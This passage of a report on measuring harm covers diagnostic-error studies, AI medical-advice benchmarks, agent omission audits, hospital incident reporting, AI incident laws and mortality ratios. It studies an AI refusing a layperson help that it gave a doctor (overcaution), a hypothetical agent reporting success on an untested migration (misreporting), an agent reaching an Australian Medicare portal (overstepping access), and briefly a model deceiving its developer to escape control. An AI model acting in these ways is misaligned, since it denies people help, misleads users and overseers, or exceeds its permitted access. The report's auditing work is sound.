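Other researchers have searched patients' records specifically for diagnostic errors. In a 2024 study led by Andrew Auerbach, pairs of trained clinicians reviewed the records of 2,428 patients who had died or been moved to intensive care at 29 American academic hospitals. The reviewers found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23.0 percent of the patients and judged that it had harmed 17.8 percent of all those reviewed. Such patients are much more likely than others to have suffered an error, so these rates do not apply to hospital patients in general. Jeffrey Schnipper, one of the researchers, made this point in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital.

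Dalal, Plombon and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, aimed to estimate the rate of harmful diagnostic errors among all patients on the general medicine service of one Boston hospital. They divided 9,147 patients into four groups by risk and reviewed a larger share of the riskier groups. The last column of the table estimates how many patients in each group had a harmful error, by dividing the number found by the share of the group reviewed.

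| Group | Reviewed | Share of group reviewed | Harmful error found | Estimate for whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care after at least 24 hours | 130 | 100% | 37 | 37 |
| Died within 90 days of admission | 141 | 38.5% | 18 | 47 |
| Complex events, such as a new need for oxygen | 298 | 7% | 23 | 330 |
| None of these | 106 | 2.4% | 6 | 250 |
| All patients | 675 | 7.4% | 84 | About 660 |

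The estimated 660 patients are 7.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 4.7 to 9.8 percent) of the 9,147. Only about an eighth of them died or went to intensive care, so a study limited to such patients would miss most harmful errors. But more than a third of the estimate comes from the six cases in the lowest-risk group, each counted as about 42 patients.

News reports treated figures from the sample as if they described all hospital patients. The subheading of HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) stated that more than half of the errors resulted in severe harm. According to the abstract, 55.1 percent of the errors in the high-risk groups did, but the researchers had oversampled those groups. After reweighting, severely harmful errors affected 1.1 percent of all patients, or about 15 percent of those with a harmful error.

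The rate of 7.2 percent is about 20 times what Bates and colleagues found with triggers in Massachusetts, where 10 diagnostic errors caused harm in 2,809 admissions. The patients differed, and Dalal and colleagues counted even mild symptoms as harm. Their reviewers also assessed each step of the diagnosis and, in about a third of cases, checked what happened to the patient up to 90 days after admission. One patient with unexplained confusion went home, although a relative worried that this was too soon, and came back with a seizure. Reviewers discovered because of the return visit that doctors had misread a test of the patient's brain activity.

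Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on whether there had been an error (kappa 0.52). Their joint verdicts agreed much more closely with those of an expert panel (0.87), but the panel had read the reviewers' forms, so its judgments were not independent. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 general medical patients (15 percent), whether or not the errors caused harm.

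### Medical advice that leaves things out

Language models that give medical advice can also do harm by omission. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 across all cases, and three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A model committed an error of omission if it failed to recommend an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommended one rated 3 or lower. An error was severe only if all three physicians had put it in the most serious category.

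In the 2026 revision, advice from 24 leading systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing, which produced potentially severe harm in 37 percent of cases. That rate was higher than any of the language models' rates, but the adviser would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only dangerous advice.

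The share due to omission is probably lower in ordinary use than in the test. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model's answer implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which the doctor asking the question may not have expected the specialist to cover. The test also measures what could happen if a doctor followed the advice and added nothing.

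Doctors leave things out too. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write plans for some of the cases, with and without AI. The physicians did better with AI, but they often omitted good recommendations it had given them. If they had adopted all of these recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than either their own answers or the AI's.

Language models also draft clinical notes from recordings of consultations, and an omission from a note can leave no trace in the patient's chart. If the draft leaves out the patient's mention of chest pain and the doctor signs it, a later reviewer will see a chart that makes sense for someone without chest pain. To count such omissions, an auditor would have to compare the notes with the recordings before the recordings are deleted.

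Advice can also understate how quickly a patient needs care, an error called under-triage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer chatbot with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The American Academy of Family Physicians reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that the chatbot under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies and overstated the urgency of 65 percent of non-urgent cases. A chatbot that favored the middle options would produce the same pattern, because emergencies can only be under-triaged and non-urgent cases can only be over-triaged.

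The format of the test also matters, because the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. In a reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), researchers in Australia gave an asthma case to several other models. Three of them were right 0 to 24 percent of the time when they had to pick a letter, and 100 percent when they could answer freely. The 52 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for real conversations.

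Newer models did better on respiratory questions in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7 percent of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3 percent and Grok 4.1 13.3 percent. In the 50 high-risk cases, the rates were 8, 16 and 22 percent respectively, but with so few cases, even the lowest true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent.

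An auditor can't rely on a model's stated confidence to find these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 95.6 percent of all their rated answers, so the rating did almost nothing to distinguish these errors from other answers.

### Harm from refusing to help

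Developers train models to refuse requests that look dangerous, so a model may refuse a question it could answer correctly. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses 60 medical scenarios to measure the harm from this caution. In one, a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left. Her psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away and her regular doctor won't prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so she asks how to reduce the dose safely.

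Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give her a schedule in all five of its graded responses, though it warned her not to stop suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist treating such a patient asked, the same model provided a schedule all five times.

For each scenario, Gringras listed six to eight essential actions in advance and marked those that a cautious model might refuse. In eight pairs of questions, five models covered 82.0 percent of the marked actions when the asker was a doctor and 68.9 percent when the asker was a layperson. They covered the other actions almost equally (72.9 and 71.2 percent). This suggests that the models knew the marked actions but withheld some of them from laypeople. However, the two versions of each question differed in more than the asker's profession, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, including its own. Gringras also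 chose scenarios in which caution and good care conflict, so the results do not show how often refusals harm people in ordinary use.

### Counting an agent's omissions

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a shop's orders to a new database. The agent copies the data, switches the shop over and reports success without testing refunds, which no longer work. Three weeks later, customers complain to a support team that doesn't know about the agent. The log records every command the agent ran, but not the test it skipped or the warning it could have given the user. Since each command succeeded, a trigger search of the log would probably find nothing.

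To count such omissions, experts can list the expected actions before reading any logs, as Wu and Gringras did for medicine. They must also finish the list before they learn the outcome, to avoid hindsight bias. For a database move, the list might include restoring a backup as a test, trying out a refund and telling the user about anything left untested. Reviewers then mark each action as done, partly done or missing. For each action, they divide the number of sessions where it was missing by the number that called for it. Software can do some of this, such as checking whether any test ran before the switch.

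A skipped check is an error, but it seldom causes harm. In a hypothetical 10,000 database moves, the agent fails to test the backup in 2,000. If 2 percent of those backups are unusable, 40 moves have no working backup, and if 5 percent of moves damage the data, about two customers lose their records. The omission would look trivial if a company counted only the losses, but counting all 2,000 omissions as accidents would exaggerate the harm a thousandfold. The company needs both numbers, since it can use the count of omissions to see what to fix before losses grow.

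Some harm appears only after the task ends. To find it, the company could contact a random sample of users after 30 and 90 days, including users whose tasks seemed to go well, and keep the logs of those sessions until the follow-up is complete. Any cutoff will miss some harm, since an agent that misses a yearly license renewal could cause a failure eleven months later. Dalal and colleagues acknowledged that 90 days was too short to reveal harm such as that from a spot on the lung that nobody followed up.

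Investigators can also start with bad outcomes and search backward. In the emergency department data, 9.7 percent of patients admitted with a stroke had made a visit in the preceding weeks that might have been a missed chance to diagnose it. Because people also go to emergency departments for unrelated reasons, the researchers subtracted an estimated background rate of 4.0 percent, which left 5.7 percent.

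The same subtraction would work for agents. A company might have 1,000 outages in a year, 120 of them in systems that an agent had changed during the week before. If agents change 7 percent of comparable systems in an ordinary week, about 70 of the 120 would be expected by coincidence, and the other 50 may be connected to the agents' work. The comparison weeks have to be equally busy, because heavy workloads could lead to both more outages and more use of agents. The subtraction also doesn't show which outages make up the 50, or whether the agent did something wrong or left something out. Experts would still have to read the 120 sessions and check them against a list of expected actions.

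### Choosing the standard

The longer the list of expected actions, the more omissions reviewers will find. Even with a fixed list, they can disagree about whether a partial answer was good enough. In IatroBench, the detailed scoring by Claude Opus 4.6 found some harm from omission in 551 responses that Gemini 3 Flash also scored. Gemini's scoring found none in 477 of them, and kappa for the two sets of scores was 0.014. Two physicians who used Gemini's scoring rules agreed with its scores about as well as they agreed with each other, so the disagreement was not simply due to careless scoring by Gemini. Gringras attributed the disagreement to those rules, which treat a refusal as nearly harmless if it directs the user to help that is available.

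The alprazolam case is open to the same dispute. According to the benchmark's own reference answer, ten days is too short to stop the drug safely, and the schedule it gives is only an incomplete emergency measure. No guideline supports that schedule. One doctor might consider the refusal abandonment, while another might think finding a temporary prescription was the right advice and a ten-day schedule was the more dangerous answer.

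A standard that penalizes only omissions encourages unnecessary actions. A chatbot could eliminate under-triage by sending everyone to the emergency room, and an agent could avoid leaving out a warning by giving dozens. Reviewers should therefore also list unnecessary actions, as Wu and colleagues did, and include cases where the right response is to refuse or do nothing.

For agents, a reasonable benchmark is what a competent person would have done with the same information and time. Several experts could separately list the actions they would expect from such a person, and the auditor could count an omission as an error only if most of them listed the missing action. The auditor could also publish totals under a stricter and a looser rule, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the rule.

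## Why reporting systems miss most harm

Hospitals learn about injuries mainly from incident reports, short accounts that staff file when something goes wrong. They rarely pay experts to search their charts for injuries. Before a report can make care safer, somebody has to notice the injury, see it as something to report and fill in the form. The hospital then has to investigate and change something.

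The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programs, has twice measured how much patient harm hospital reporting systems miss. Each time, its reviewers searched the records of a random sample of Medicare patients for harm, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured each event. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in 2012, found that hospitals had missed 86 percent of the events. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, found that the share had fallen to 49 percent.

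| Step | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events that hospitals answered questions about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear |
| Investigated | 28 of the 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 of the 40 | 11 of the same 48 |

In the first study, about one harm event in 59 led to a change in policy or practice. If the 48 events in the second study were typical of the captured ones, the figure there was about one in 12.

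Part of this improvement may come from the second study's inclusion of events picked up by a hospital's "other surveillance systems" as well as by incident reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, record reviews had flagged 54 percent of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40 percent. Staff may not be filing many more reports than before. If the hospitals had also missed all the unclear cases, the missed share would be 65 percent instead of 49.

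### From the injury to the form

For the 2012 study, hospital administrators explained why staff had not reported each missed event. In 62 percent of all events, the administrators thought staff had not believed there was anything to report. Often this was because nobody seemed to have made an error (12 percent of all events), the injury was an expected side effect (12 percent), or it did little harm (11 percent). Another 8 percent were so common that staff no longer thought of them as incidents. The administrators wanted staff to report any harm, but many staff apparently reported only what looked like mistakes.

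A further 25 percent were events of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. The administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. Even if urging staff to be more conscientious had produced every one of these missing reports, the hospitals would still have captured only 38 percent of the harm.

These explanations are weaker evidence than the counts because they came from administrators about two years after the events, rather than from the nurses and doctors who hadn't reported them. Fear of blame is not among the listed reasons, but staff may be especially unlikely to tell administrators about it.

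Staff gave similar answers in the second study. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff did not consider the injury to be harm in 46 percent of the missed events. In 20 percent, it was hard to tell the injury from the patient's disease, and in 16 percent, the event did not meet the hospital's criteria. Several hospitals wanted reports only of serious injuries and deaths. Staff said their systems should have captured just 8 percent of the missed events.

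The system misses serious injuries as well as trivial ones. In the 2012 study, staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding in patients on blood thinners. The later study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture serious events than temporary ones.

The kind of event had more effect on whether staff reported it. Staff reported every patient fall in the 2012 sample but only 1 of 17 injuries related to catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection or a blood clot develops over days. Some administrators worried that the large number of fall reports had led them to spend too much on preventing falls.

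### What happens to a report

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reproduces a hospital incident report. At 2:20 in the afternoon, a forgetful patient at high risk of falling got up alone and fell in the bathroom. Staff had walked the patient there several times that day. An employee logged the fall five minutes later and noted bruising, pain in the left ribs and an X-ray that confirmed no injury. The box for contributing factors contains "N/A". The report is prompt and detailed, but it does not record why the patient did not call for help this time or whether the mattress sensor had sounded.

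Some reports never reached the people who could have compared them. Staff had entered 11 of the 40 captured events in separate logs, such as those for infections or skin wounds, and the hospital's safety officers usually saw only a periodic summary. The hospital had not kept the full report for 21 of the 40 events.

Hospitals left 12 of the events uninvestigated because they suspected that these were isolated and unlikely to recur. But a hospital that receives reports of only one event in seven has little basis for judging whether an event is isolated. Suppose a faulty pump injures seven patients in a year, and staff report each injury with a probability of 14 percent. The hospital has a 35 percent chance of receiving no reports and a 40 percent chance of receiving exactly one, so about three times out of four it would see either nothing or one apparently isolated case.

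The later study suggests that investigations had become less common. Hospitals investigated 17 of 48 events, compared with 28 of 40 in the earlier study. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* compares the 17 with all 94 captured events. This makes the hospitals look worse than the evidence supports, because HHS OIG had too little information about the other 46. Hospitals that decided not to investigate said the harm was not preventable, was a known risk of the treatment, or had an obvious cause that they had already fixed.

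### Reports that the law requires

Hospitals must also report some kinds of harm to outside authorities. Medicare requires reports of certain infections and can cut payments to hospitals that do not comply. As of October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report other events, mostly very serious ones.

Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, checked the 94 captured events against these rules. CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs Medicare. Fifteen events met the criteria, and the hospitals had reported five of them. They had reported four of the nine infections reportable to CMS but only one of the eight events reportable to a state (two events were reportable to both). The unreported events included two deaths. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery.

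With only 15 events, the true national share could be anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent. Maxwell also counted an event as unreported if the hospital answered "don't know", so hospitals may have made a few reports that nobody could find. But a hospital can't report an event it has not captured. If the other events were as likely to meet the criteria, hospitals should have reported about 42 of all 266 events to an authority, and five reports would be 12 percent of that number. The previous study of state reporting found 3 reports where 35 were required.

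Some of the failures came from confusion. One hospital did not report a *C. difficile* infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the federal reviewers found that it developed more than three days after admission. Such a mistake also benefits the hospital, and the files seldom show whether staff misunderstood a rule or preferred the reading that required no report.

Reporting is also incomplete outside hospitals. Nursing homes failed to report 43 percent of their residents' serious falls, and home health agencies failed to report more than half, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Injuries from such falls are among the easiest to recognize, so better definitions alone would not produce complete reports.

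Few people check whether the systems work. Officials at the organizations that accredit hospitals told HHS OIG in 2012 that their inspectors look at how a hospital uses its safety data but seldom at how it collects them. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that CMS have inspectors prioritize the rule that requires hospitals to track harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation that November as unimplemented.

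### Why reports cannot give a rate

As with the AI incident databases, the number of reports can rise simply because people report a larger share of the harm. Suppose harmful events in a hospital fall from 300 to 200 a year while the share that staff report rises from 14 to 35 percent. The hospital will receive 70 reports instead of 42, so care will seem more dangerous even though fewer patients were harmed.

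The share of drug injuries that gets reported can change greatly without a matching change in the number of injuries. One Korean hospital recorded 28 drug reactions in the three years before it introduced a computerized reporting program and 636 in the two years after, according to *Differences between Drug-Induced and Contrast Media-Induced Adverse Reactions*. That is about 34 times as many per year.

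Even in the same region, two reporting systems can differ in how many reports they receive and which drugs those reports involve. *Characterizing and Comparing Adverse Drug Events Documented in 2 Spontaneous Reporting Systems* examined reports from one region of British Columbia between December 2019 and December 2022, when one system received 375 and the other 2,660. Two dyes for medical scans and a diabetes drug accounted for nearly half the reports in the smaller system, whereas a common blood pressure drug was prominent in the larger one. Ranking drugs by number of reports would therefore produce a different list for each system.

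Hospitals cannot correct for underreporting with a fixed multiplier because the share of harm that goes unreported varies greatly. Direct surveillance and computerized searches find up to eight times as many drug injuries as voluntary reports, according to *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, and Classen's early study in Utah found a ratio close to that. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, triggers found injuries from antifungal drugs at 37 times the rate of spontaneous reports. For harm of all kinds, *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites the 2016 review as finding that voluntary reports pick up about 4 percent of what triggers do, a 25-fold difference.

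The reliable way to measure how much harm reports miss is to find harm independently and then look for matching reports, as the Inspector General did. A company could do this by auditing its agents' logs. In the hypothetical audit described earlier, suppose users had reported 5 of the 40 harmful sessions in the flagged sample and neither of the 2 in the unflagged sample. Each flagged session that the experts read represents 50 flagged sessions, so users would have reported about 250 of the estimated 2,980 harmful sessions, or 8 percent.

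Reports are much better at revealing hazards and their causes than at counting harm. Suppose a nurse reaches for the wrong vial because two drugs have nearly identical labels, and notices in time. The patient's chart will show one correct injection. Only the nurse can tell the hospital about the labels, and one report is enough to justify separating the vials. The administrators in the 2012 study knew their reports were incomplete but valued them because the people involved could describe the circumstances in detail.

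Likewise, when a user stops an agent just before it deletes something, the log may contain the cancelled command, but the user can explain why the instruction was easy to misread. For this purpose, reports need to describe many different hazards, and little is lost if most repeats of the same hazard go unreported.

### How aviation persuaded people to report

Aviation has the best-known solution to people's reluctance to report their own mistakes. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program but decided that pilots would be more candid with an outside body. Since 1976, NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licenses, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

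American patient safety organizations, which Congress authorized in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, work in a similar way. Hospitals report to them voluntarily, and AHRQ oversees them.

| Design choice | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Patient safety organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the regulator | NASA receives the reports, and the FAA handles enforcement | The organizations have no power to punish hospitals |
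| Confidentiality | NASA removes names and other identifying details | Federal law restricts disclosure |
| Legal protection | The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days | Plaintiffs generally cannot use the protected material in court |
| Feedback | NASA publishes a newsletter and alerts people who can fix a hazard | The organizations analyze reports and send hospitals recommendations |

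The aviation protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a person with another violation in the previous five years does not qualify for the waiver.

In *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, the HHS Inspector General concluded that the program had helped some hospitals but had fallen short as a means of national learning. Some hospitals still doubted the legal protections and were reluctant to share data. Definitions of harm varied so much that the reports were difficult to combine. The patient safety organizations had also failed to work meaningfully with patients and families.

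Incentives may be another reason for the difference. A pilot who reports a mistake can avoid a penalty, but the 2005 law gives a nurse no comparable benefit for reporting one.

Confidentiality rules meant to encourage reporting can also keep auditors from counting the reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 79 captured events that hospitals did not have to report to an authority, they voluntarily reported 7 to outside bodies. The true number may be higher, because the federal auditors could not count reports to patient safety organizations, which the 2005 law keeps confidential.

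### Reporting channels for AI

Since 1972, ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, has run a free, confidential channel for reporting device problems. It expanded the channel to cover AI in August 2026, according to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026). Clinicians can now report wrong outputs and unsafe behavior by AI tools, including near misses. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider risk, they send a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

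ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of whom managed quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and specialized to show how common such errors are. But if about a third of such staff can't tell whether they have seen an AI error, many errors will go unreported.

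Two proposals would extend reporting beyond medicine. In one, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho argue that tests before release cannot reveal every risk of a general-purpose model, and that private companies hold most of the information about what happens afterwards. They want developers and businesses that use their models to report failures, misuse and unexpected behavior to a system that government can build up gradually.

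*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes three streams of incident reports. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organizations could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate open channel. All three streams would use the same standard classification. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, as transport safety boards do, and software might collect some of the technical data automatically.

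Dixon and Frase blame medicine's gaps partly on its reliance on voluntary reports. Maxwell's results suggest that a legal duty helps less than they hope, since hospitals failed to make two-thirds of the reports the law required. The proposal for automatic collection addresses the earlier and larger loss of reports, which happens because nobody recognizes the harm. Medicine is also moving toward automatic collection. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a Massachusetts patient safety agency, planned a pilot in which software would search hospital records for harm in near real time.

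### Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

Some laws already require AI incident reports. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act require them from developers of the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act requires them for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk."

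| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable public authority | In force since January 1, 2026 |
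| New York | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| European Union, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Generally 15 days after the provider becomes aware, 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest disruptions | The national market surveillance authority | High-risk duties postponed to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 |
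| European Union, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2, 2025 |

These triggers leave out most of the accidents an agent is likely to cause. An agent that deletes a small company's customer records has probably injured nobody, so the loss would not count as a critical safety incident under California's act. The act covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A near miss like the email-copying scripts that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 could easily fall outside the act.

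The narrow scope is reasonable, because officials would struggle to find the dangerous failures if every failed command led to a report. But it also means that the mandatory reports will provide almost no information about common accidents, so that information will have to come from the voluntary channels.

California's law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public. Members of the public will seldom have the agent's logs, but they may notice harm that the developer cannot see.

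### The Medicare portal in Australia

An incident in Australia shows how much a deadline's starting point matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10.

At least 72 days therefore passed between the access and the notification, including at least 32 before OpenAI knew. The notification came between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August that was. If the limit for notification after discovery had been 72 hours, Canberra would have been notified at least a week sooner. A 15-day limit might have made no difference if OpenAI found out in the last days of August.

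None of these deadlines would have shortened the first stage. Under the laws in California, New York and the European Union, the deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, becomes aware of it or determines that it happened. A developer that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and have to file fewer reports. In hospitals, too, the duty to report did not uncover harm that staff had not recognized.

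Under all three laws, the report goes to a regulator or another authority. None requires the developer to warn the organization whose system the agent entered, although that organization may be the only one able to close the gap or work out which records somebody could have seen. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require such a warning.

### Who should make the report

The developer usually has the best evidence, because it holds the logs, knows which version of the model was running and can look for the same behavior at other customers. It also has the most to lose from a report, which may bring a fine, a lawsuit or a delayed product. The hospital that classified its patient's infection as present on admission was in the same position, since it held the chart and decided whether the case counted.

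Users and victims have less reason to hide an accident, but they know less about it. A shop owner can report that refunds stopped working without knowing that an agent moved the database three weeks earlier. Patients are often no better informed. In the 2025 study, hospitals had told patients about only around a third of the harm events, according to TechTarget.

A regulator could therefore collect reports from both customers and developers and match them. If a customer reports a loss and the developer does not, the regulator has a reason to ask for the log. This would not reveal losses that neither side noticed. Competitors or angry customers might also submit false claims, so somebody would have to check the evidence before publishing anything.

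Mandatory and voluntary reports also need separate systems. A company should not be able to keep a death secret by reporting it through a confidential channel. But if engineers expect every near miss to reach a prosecutor, they will stop writing near misses down. The Institute of Medicine recommended separate systems in 1999 for this reason, and aviation similarly excludes accidents and crimes from its confidential reporting. For AI agents, the law could require serious harm to be reported to a regulator. An independent body without enforcement powers could collect all other reports, remove the names, and tell developers and users what it learned.

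Mandatory reporting would still depend on the developer's honesty unless somebody checked for unreported incidents. The Inspector General discovered the missing hospital reports only because federal reviewers had read the charts first. A regulator of AI agents could similarly have independent experts read a random sample of logs each year, list the incidents that met the legal definition, and check how many the developer had reported.

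## Hospital mortality ratios and other safety scores

Chart review is slow and staff reports miss most harm, so regulators and rating companies also calculate safety scores from data that hospitals already collect for billing and administration. The best known is the standardized mortality ratio, which compares the number of patients who died at a hospital with the number a statistical model expects:

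standardized mortality ratio = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths × 100

A hospital with as many deaths as expected scores 100, and a lower score looks better. Dividing by expected deaths should make the comparison fair, because a hospital that treats many frail, elderly people will have more deaths than one that mostly does knee replacements.

### Building a ratio

Brian Jarman, a professor at Imperial College London, introduced the English version in 1999, and the company Dr Foster Intelligence began publishing hospitals' scores in 2001. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues describe the model behind the scores in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2009). The model covers 56 groups of diagnoses that account for 80 percent of hospital deaths. Statisticians use national records to estimate how the risk of death varies with a patient's diagnosis, age, sex,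 other illnesses, recent emergency admissions and the poverty of the area where the patient lives. The model also includes whether the patient was admitted as an emergency and whether the patient came for palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure the disease. It gives each patient a probability of dying, and the sum of these probabilities is the hospital's expected number of deaths.

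The table shows a simplified calculation for a hypothetical hospital where 100 patients died. After a first calculation, the hospital's coders, who translate doctors' notes into standard codes, add the palliative care code to 40 of the older emergency patients.

| Patients | Risk of death in the model | Patients before recoding | Expected deaths before | Patients after recoding | Expected deaths after |
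|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned admission | 0.1% | 4,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Emergency, under 65 | 1% | 3,000 | 30 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Emergency, 65 or over | 10% | 600 | 60 | 560 | 56 |
| Palliative care | 60% | 10 | 6 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | | 7,610 | 100 | 7,610 | 120 |

The ratio falls from 100 to 83, although the same 100 people died. The new codes may be correct, if the 40 patients were dying when they arrived. But the hospital benefits only because it uses the code more freely than other hospitals. If every hospital did the same, a larger share of patients with the code would be survivors, and the next update of the model would assign the code a lower risk.

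### Mid Staffordshire

The best-known dispute over the ratio concerned Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) in the English Midlands. In one calculation for 2005–06, the model predicted 698.6 deaths there and 878 patients died, for a ratio of 126. The 95 percent confidence interval was 118 to 134, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

When Dr Foster published the trust's high score in April 2007, the trust's managers blamed poor coding, and the regional health authority commissioned research into the ratio. Neither did much to find out how the patients who died had been treated. The national regulator opened an investigation in 2008 and found poor care.

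Mid Staffordshire's score then improved much faster than its care. *Patient coding and the ratings game*, by the journalist Hawkes (2010), pointed out that Dr Foster ranked the trust the ninth safest in England in 2009, while regulators were calling for urgent improvement. *The coding maze*, a second article by Hawkes, published by Straight Statistics, looked at deaths among patients with broken hips. About 10 percent of these patients die, a share that had changed little in decades, yet Mid Staffordshire's ratio for them was 19.87, which implied that it had prevented four out of five expected deaths. The trust told Hawkes that the figure was right and credited better coding.

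A coding manager at the trust later explained that a patient who broke a hip and then spent a long time in hospital with pneumonia might belong under pneumonia. That decision can be reasonable for each patient and still distort the score. Suppose 200 patients have broken hips and 20 die, which is the expected number. If coders move 16 of the dead to pneumonia but leave the survivors under broken hips, 184 patients and 4 deaths remain. Expected deaths fall only to 18.4, so the ratio for broken hips drops from 100 to 22. The 16 deaths still count toward the hospital's overall ratio, but under a diagnosis that may carry a higher expected risk.

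Palliative care codes caused a more bitter argument. In March 2007, new national rules let hospitals use the code for more kinds of patients. A year later, its use rose steeply at three trusts in the same region, reaching about 30 percent at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40 percent at George Eliot and 78 percent at Walsall. These appear to be shares of the patients who died. In 2011, HSJ, a British magazine for health managers, reported that Jarman had told a public inquiry the trusts were "removing deaths" from their records in a "concerted effort". Nobody proved this, and Walsall said it had been using the code too little and that its coders then misread an instruction to correct the problem.

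Honest recoding can have a large effect too. Walsall's ratio fell by more than 30 percent in three years, and its medical director told Hawkes that palliative care coding accounted for a third of the improvement. Across England, the share of deaths with the palliative care code rose from 5 percent in 2007–08 to 11.3 percent in the spring of 2009. Dr Foster reported that ratios had fallen by 7 percent in one year, but the number of hospital deaths had not fallen. Jarman attributed this to hospitals treating sicker patients and saving more of them. Fuller coding would produce the same pattern, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

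### When risk adjustment adds bias

The research that the regional authority commissioned led to a paper in which Mohammed and colleagues argued that risk adjustment can make a comparison less fair. In their example, two identical hospitals each admit 7,000 patients, 1,000 at each of seven levels of additional illness, and each hospital has 1,500 deaths. Hospital A records every illness, but hospital B leaves many out, so its patients look healthier than they are and the model predicts only 743 deaths. Hospital A scores 100 and hospital B scores 202, although a simple count of deaths would have correctly shown that they were equal.

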